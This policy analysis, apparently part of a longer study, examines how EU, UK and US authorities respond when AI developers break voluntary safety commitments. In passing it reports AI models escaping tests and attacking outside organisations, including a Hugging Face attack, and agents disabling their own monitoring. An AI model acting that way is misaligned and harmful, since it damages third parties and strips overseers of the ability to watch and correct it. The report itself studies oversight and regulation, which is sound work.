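From 2 August 2026 the Commission could fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission described dialogue as its first choice and wrote that it might use its formal powers, including fines, where dialogue was not enough. It can also discuss a serious risk with a company before ordering it to act. If the company offers voluntary commitments in that discussion, the Commission can make them binding.

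| Possible response | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compliance talks | Since August 2025 |
| Requests for information | Since August 2026, with further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November |
| Evaluation of a model by the AI Office | None announced |
| Order to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fine | None announced |

Sources differ by several days on when the first requests went out. Mätzler gives 24 August and Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably right, because the Commission had confirmed the requests by 26 August, when Borak reported them in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Mondaq's date of 29 August may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions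 the post in its report of a further Commission statement on 1 September.

The AI Office sent two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor joined the informal talks. Mondaq counts more than 30 companies in the second set alone. But TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes a statement in which Regnier refers to more than 30 companies across both areas, so 30 is more likely the rough total.

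According to Mondaq's description, a company that had published no summary but had taken part in the talks would not have received the second set. This makes reasonable use of a small staff and rewards companies for talking to the regulator. It also lets a company delay by continuing to talk, the weakness Ayres and Braithwaite saw in persuasion without a credible next step.

Regnier played the letters down as simple requests for information and stressed that dialogue with all the companies would continue. But according to Mondaq, a provider of a general-purpose model risks a fine if it ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer. The August letters therefore carried a risk of fines that no letter from the AI Office could have carried in July.

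### Questions about the escaped models

The summer's hacking incidents gave the Commission an early and difficult case. OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, had told it about their models' attacks on outside organisations before the public knew, Commission officials said in a Reuters report by Foo (2026). A cooperative relationship should produce this kind of disclosure, but the AI Office judged the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. In October, Virkkunen confirmed in an interview reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that both companies and several Chinese firms were among those that had received formal requests.

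All the companies answered. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. She also noted that several American states were investigating.

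The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. If that exemption covers a model that breaks out of a test, the Commission may have no breach to punish. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the Parliament's negotiators on the Act, replied that this did not give enough legal certainty and that the Act would need updating if it did not cover such incidents.

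The code may cover more than the law here. Under its safety chapter, companies should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including its development. A signatory whose model escaped during testing could therefore have fallen short of the code without breaking the Act. In that case the Commission, like the governments that obtained the Seoul commitments, could not fine the company for breaking its promise.

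Some critics want the Commission to move faster. In November three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to EU leaders, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the groups want the Commission to follow its requests with the full range of further steps, from evaluating models to removing them from the market and imposing fines. They also want the EU to develop its own ability to check companies' claims, since the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

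Their second demand seems more urgent than the first, because the Commission would find it hard to defend a fine without knowing how many incidents had occurred. By early December 2026 it had apparently not announced any finding of a breach or any fine against a provider of a general-purpose model. Four months is a short time for a European investigation, so this doesn't yet mean that the tolerance has continued informally.

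### Judging the grace period from one case

The Commission's experience shows that a regulator can announce a period of tolerance and end it on time. It sent its first formal requests three weeks after the promised date, and the recipients included prominent signatories. The largest signatories were all still on the code's list of signatories in April 2026, but nothing had yet happened to make them leave. An order requiring a signatory to do something expensive would better test whether they will stay.

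It is much harder to tell whether leniency won any signatures. Most of the large companies that signed had already made similar promises at Seoul, and lighter paperwork might have been enough to attract them. Meta refused to sign despite the same offer of leniency. To measure the effect, the Commission would have had to offer the grace period to some companies but not to similar ones, which would have been unfair and probably impossible with so few developers.

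Comparing signatories with companies that did not sign would also be misleading. The non-signatories, which include Meta and the Chinese developers, differ from the signatories in many other ways, and neither group faced fines during the year. Comparing the same companies before and after August 2026 would help a little, but the hacking incidents became public days before the Commission's powers took effect. If a company became more careful that autumn, the reason might have been fear of fines or fear of another such incident.

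The Act's deadlines offer a better comparison. The same developer may have one model whose training-data summary was due in 2025 and an older model whose summary is not due until August 2027. If developers publish summaries for the newer models soon after fines become possible but leave the older ones until 2027, the deadlines are probably affecting their behaviour. This would show whether companies wait until a duty has a penalty behind it, though not whether the good-faith promise helped.

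### Twitter's exit from the disinformation code

No major company had left the AI code by April 2026, but Twitter's departure from an earlier European code shows what can happen when a signatory leaves. Twitter signed the strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation in June 2022, a few months before Elon Musk bought the company. Signatories promised, among other things, to keep advertising money away from disinformation, to make political advertising more transparent and to give researchers access to data. In February 2023 the Commission publicly criticised Twitter's first progress report for lacking information. Twitter left the code in May.

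That order of events fits the fear that even mild criticism drives companies out. But Musk had cut much of the company's staff and opposed many of its former content policies, so Twitter might well have left anyway.

The code carried no penalty for leaving. Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner for digital policy, responded to Twitter's exit by saying that fighting disinformation would soon be a legal obligation. From 25 August 2023, the Digital Services Act required Twitter, as a very large platform, to assess and reduce the risks it posed to elections and public debate. Twitter also had to pay for a yearly independent audit, keep a searchable archive of its advertisements and give qualified researchers access to public data. The maximum fine for a breach was 6% of worldwide turnover. Leaving the code freed Twitter from its more detailed commitments and reporting, but the company still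 had these legal duties.

The Commission opened formal proceedings against the company, by then called X, in December 2023. Two years later it fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue check marks, defects in its advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to data. The abandoned code had also covered advertising archives and researchers' access to data. The Commission was still investigating how X dealt with disinformation. Later that month the United States barred Breton from entering the country and accused him of pressing American platforms to censor speech, so the Commission has reason to expect political trouble if it fines American AI developers.

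The law let the Commission act against a company that had left the code, which the code alone would not have done. But the fine came two and a half years after the company left, and an AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

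## American and British responses to broken AI commitments

Unlike the European Commission, the British government has no law on advanced AI models, so it has mostly kept talking to developers that fell short of their commitments. American officials paid little public attention to whether companies kept their 2023 promises. They became much tougher in the autumn of 2026, when a federal agency announced an investigation of leading developers the day after those developers signed new promises at the White House.

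### British access to unreleased models

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed in general terms to let governments test their most advanced models before release. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to run the tests. The Financial Times reported that by February 2024 companies were asking how long the tests would take and how the institute would give feedback. In April, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer that had given the institute anything like early access.

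The other companies had not clearly broken a promise, because the Bletchley agreement did not specify how early they had to share a model or how much access they had to give. The government does not seem to have criticised them publicly, and it kept negotiating. By the end of 2024 the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The British government's patience may have helped a little, but both companies had signed testing agreements with the American institute that August, and they may have cared more about their own government's wishes than about Britain's.

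British access still depends on the consent of developers and, apparently, of the US government. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The institute disclosed that month that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. If a developer withholds a model at its own government's request, a British sanction would punish the company for a decision it may not have been free to make.

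Britain would also have few ways to punish it. At a parliamentary hearing on 13 October 2026, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that he could not stop a company from releasing a model even if the institute thought it dangerous, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* describes new promises that OpenAI and Anthropic made at the same hearing. If the institute or the intelligence services warned that a model was dangerous, OpenAI would investigate at once and could halt its release or training. Anthropic would withdraw the model if the evidence was convincing. Both companies would decide for themselves whether a warning justified action, and both pointed out that they can't always switch off a model that runs on another company's computers.

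### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The clearest British dispute over a breach began in March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a short report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Android Police's *Google Gemini's frenzied AI releases seem to sideline AI safety reports* reports that Google called the model experimental and said it would publish the card once the model was public and stable. Google had already finished its safety testing. But people could use the model for free, so the label "experimental" reflected Google's plans for the model more than the public's exposure to it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google no longer called experimental, had no card either.

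Google also did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether the British institute had tested the new model, as it had earlier versions of Gemini. Google published a brief model card in mid-April and detailed test results on 28 April, more than a month after the release.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The campaign group PauseAI UK (2025) organised their open letter, which relied on the eighth paragraph of those commitments. Under that paragraph, companies explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing their models. A company could therefore comply by admitting that it had involved nobody, but Google's report mentioned outside testers without naming them. According to TIME, the signatories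 included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and warned that the release "sets a dangerous precedent".

Google answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the institute had received the model. But it had shared the model only after releasing it, so the institute could not have warned anyone beforehand. Google's best defence is that the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on each new model. The delay still defeated much of the purpose of a safety report, which is to inform people before they rely on a model.

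The government does not appear to have responded publicly, so the criticism came only from individual members of Parliament. Meta and xAI were arguably publishing less about their own tests at the time, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and criticism from British politicians was more likely to embarrass it. When Google released Gemini 3 that November, it said it had given the institute early access. The letter may have helped, although Google had shared earlier models before anyone complained.

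### Proposals for a British law

British MPs had grown less patient by autumn 2026. The House of Commons committee on business and innovation summoned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to the October hearing to ask, among other things, whether they would accept compulsory testing and incident reporting, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. Anthropic's representative told the committee that voluntary commitments were not enough. OpenAI's representative wanted some binding rules, starting with incident reporting. Google DeepMind's would not endorse a binding framework and preferred to work on standards, while Meta's praised Britain's existing industry-specific regulators.

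LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reported that OpenAI also offered its decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence for that claim. The decision was costly, so it is stronger evidence than a statement of good intentions. But outsiders would not have known if OpenAI had decided the other way about a similar model.

In November the committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes the proposed regulator, which could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a release. It would be separate from the institute, which would keep its technical role. The separation seems sensible because developers may speak more freely to testers who can't fine them, although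 the testers would still need to pass on serious findings. A committee can only recommend a law, so for now the proposal adds to the threat of legislation but doesn't change what British officials can do about a broken promise.

### The White House Accord

American officials had an earlier opportunity to respond to breaches of voluntary commitments. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories of the Biden administration's commitments whether they would still honour them, for its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Only a handful said publicly that they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and the White House did not respond. By the end of that year, the companies had met on average only about half of the researchers' indicators. They could let their promises lapse without announcing an exit, because the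 new administration showed little interest in those promises.

The Accord of 29 September 2026 gave the Trump administration promises of its own to look after. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for hacking, biological and chemical dangers.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
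3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

The Accord has no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies, sets no qualifications for auditors and does not require anyone to publish audit reports.

The wording is also weak. The companies "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and they use the firmer "will" only for a promise to meet regularly. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argues that government lawyers would immediately strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove such statements false. Its author used to work on agreements for the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, and by law those agreements must be effective, verifiable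 and enforceable. The criticism goes slightly too far. Near the end of the text, in a passage quoted by The Western Journal, the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", so a company that hired no auditor would find it hard to argue that it had promised nothing.

The main argument for the Accord is its flexibility. A rule that companies must have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than a rule about how to build a model. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that companies can choose specialist auditors without waiting for the government to license them. It also expects the audits to help courts distinguish recklessness from accident, which is one of the hardest judgements after a breach.

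The Accord also attracted companies that had avoided stricter promises. Meta refused to sign the European code and xAI signed only one chapter, but both signed the Accord. But wide participation matters less if the promise requires little, and the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* noted that companies already took some of the promised measures in some form. A future developer that never signed would have no duties under the Accord.

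Auditing is the most promising of the four layers, but two signatories could both meet the auditing commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a company could hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was auditing, or exclude its largest risks from the audit. Her firm sells AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap is real. Since the reports can stay secret, an auditor could find a serious failure without other companies or the public learning of it.

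Cato mainly worries that the government has too much freedom to punish. The Accord does not specify whether a company that falls short would face a lawsuit, a fine or a near-ban from the market, for example through export controls. It also leaves open whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. A company that can't predict the sanction may promise less, and an administration could use this discretion to be lenient with its friends, much as lenders were with favoured borrowers.

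### Dates for the Accord

On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on the first dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
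| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates are an improvement, because outsiders can now ask on 1 January whether each company has an auditor. Some of the milestones are still easy to meet. A company could set its internal standards low, and one whose board committee had not met could reply that it had only aimed for a meeting. The White House did not announce what it would do if a company missed a date. It could at least publish which companies had met each one, which would take little effort and show the others that somebody was checking.

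### Broken promises and consumer law

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if a company uses it to mislead people. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long considered a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

Consumer law is better at punishing hidden breaches than at preventing developers from openly abandoning their commitments. A developer that advertises outside expert testing of every model before release deceives its customers if it skips the tests and keeps the advertisement, but it is probably no longer deceiving anyone if it openly announces that it will stop the tests. Consumer law also works better on claims of fact, such as "we have hired an independent auditor", than on opinions, such as those beginning "we believe each company should". The December milestones may therefore matter more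 than the Accord's original wording.

The FTC has long used consumer law to enforce privacy promises. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook accepted a binding order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice of this kind, so it usually gets an order first and seeks a fine if the company breaks it. An AI developer's voluntary promise could become a legal duty in this way, but in Facebook's case the fine came eight years after the accusation.

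The FTC made its inquiry into AI companies public on 30 September 2026, one day after the Accord was signed (Ruberry, 2026, *FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms*). According to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had begun the inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, so it was not a response to any breach of the Accord.

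On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that they covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC would need the marketing materials to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Infobae.

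An agency demands documents to find out whether there is a case, so none of this means that either company broke the law. By early December the FTC had apparently announced no finding or lawsuit against either one. Inc. Russia notes that the FTC had also sent OpenAI a 20-page demand in 2023 about how the company assessed its models' risks. No enforcement action seems to have followed. An inquiry is still a burden, and on the day of the demand for testimony, Anthropic warned future shareholders that the investigation might be expensive and might force it to change the design of its models.

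Ferguson also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force. In early October the group accused Anthropic of "fraudulent" use of government systems and ordered all AI companies to report and fix such incidents immediately. A threat is more credible when the official negotiating with companies can also investigate them. But companies may then be careful about what they admit in meetings about the Accord.

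### California's law and its lawsuit

California's SB 53 applies more directly to safety promises, because it makes published frameworks binding. It also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Only the attorney general can sue for its penalties, so the Midas Project can complain about a breach but can't take a developer to court under that law.

The Midas Project made its first complaint in February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had classed as a high cybersecurity risk. For such models, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against behaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group saw no sign of these safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to act alone over long periods. It had explained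 this reading in the model's safety report, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

OpenAI may have read its rule correctly, but it wrote the rule and published the clarification with the release that depended on it. An investigator could test the explanation by asking for older internal documents. If OpenAI's staff had read the rule this way months earlier, the dispute would be about poor drafting. It would look more like a breach if the reading first appeared when the safeguards threatened to delay the release.

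The second complaint, in September, concerned the risk tiers that OpenAI had promised but not assigned. According to Forlini, it covered three releases after May, the last of which was GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity under its older policy, so it had not ignored the danger. Three violations of SB 53 would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. A fine that small would matter to OpenAI mainly because it would be an official finding that the company had broken its commitment.

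Neither complaint appears to have led to enforcement action by early December. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, pursued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack instead. A coalition of 15 states had already demanded more transparency from the company in August, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta opened an investigation, demanded documents, and then sued on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times dates the demand for documents to September, while IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) dates it to October. This sequence is close to the escalation that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, and the lawsuit came about four months after the attack.

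| Law | When a broken promise matters | Main penalty | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal ban on deceptive practices | The company misled consumers | A binding order, then fines for breaking it | Inquiry, no finding |
| SB 53 | The company did not follow its published framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Two complaints by the Midas Project, no known action on them |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The promise was part of an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | $2,500 per violation, court orders and loss of profits | Lawsuit against OpenAI, no ruling |

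The reported claims in Bonta's lawsuit do not include one under SB 53. The penalty is $2,500 per violation, and a court may count each misleading statement, or each customer it reached, as a separate violation, so 10,000 violations would bring a penalty of $25 million. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices and change how it operates, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An order to change its testing could affect OpenAI much more than the penalties.

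Money from the AI industry had helped California turn a budget deficit into a surplus, so Bonta's lawsuit is some evidence that a government can act against a company it benefits from. A year earlier, when OpenAI needed his approval for its restructuring, it had signed a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico. Bonta could insist on binding terms because only he and a few other officials could give the approval OpenAI wanted.

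### Whether enforcement discourages promises and disclosure

If officials can use a company's promises and reports against it, its lawyers will probably advise it to promise and publish less. Bonta's complaint, for example, cites OpenAI's report in October that its agents had disabled monitoring, and a later research paper in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. His figure of more than 80 incidents also came from OpenAI. According to Inc. Russia, the FTC official who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said executives' own public and private warnings about the technology were one reason for the inquiry.

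The inquiry also includes METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* explains that METR does not accept money from the companies it evaluates but relies on them for access to their models. Developers that expect a regulator to collect everything they tell an evaluator may tell the evaluator less or insist on approving what it publishes.

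So far there is little sign of this. On 15 October, the day after the FTC sent its demands, Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had office space and much the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's prior approval, with limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. In November METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, a result that did not fit the company's wish to appear cautious.

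This evidence has limits. Before the FTC's inquiry became public, Anthropic had already promised to bring in outside evaluators, and backing out would have been embarrassing. OpenAI was still publishing bad news in October and November, but nobody outside the company knows what it left out. OpenAI had also not fully answered Bonta's questions, perhaps because its lawyers expected a lawsuit. Any effect on promises may not appear until companies next rewrite their frameworks and choose between "will" and "should".

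All six signatories were still taking part in the Accord when they agreed on its dates in December, two months after the FTC's inquiry became public, so the inquiry had not driven any of them out. However, they had little to gain by leaving, because it would not have protected them from the inquiry.

A regulator can reduce the risk of concealment by penalizing disclosed incidents less than hidden ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company pays a penalty of 2 for an incident it reports, and an unreported incident has a one in five chance of being discovered. The penalty for hiding an incident must then exceed 10, or the company saves money on average by staying silent. If the regulator cuts the penalty for reported incidents to 1, the penalty for hiding them only needs to exceed 5. American officials should be careful here, because OpenAI and Anthropic received the FTC's first known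 demands for documents, while Google had disclosed its intrusions only after a newspaper asked about them. If companies conclude that openness attracts investigators, they may also wait to disclose incidents until a newspaper asks.

Losing some promises would do no harm, because a company that stops advertising safeguards it doesn't have misleads fewer people. It would be worse if companies stopped reporting incidents or sharing test results, but governments can prevent part of that by making the reports compulsory. SB 53 already requires the largest developers to report the most serious safety incidents to the state.

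Some developers now want more binding rules. OpenAI published proposals for a federal framework in June. KTVU reported that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and for a ban on training or releasing models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. He also delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Both companies were under investigation by then, so the prospect of enforcement had not made them afraid of more duties.

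They may have other reasons to want these duties. A law would bind rivals who promise less, and large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of companies that lobbied for regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law, and warned that this could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. His suspicion is a good reason to examine the details of a proposed law, such as whether small developers could afford its tests, but a weaker reason to keep the promises voluntary, because then the most careful companies bear costs that their rivals can avoid.
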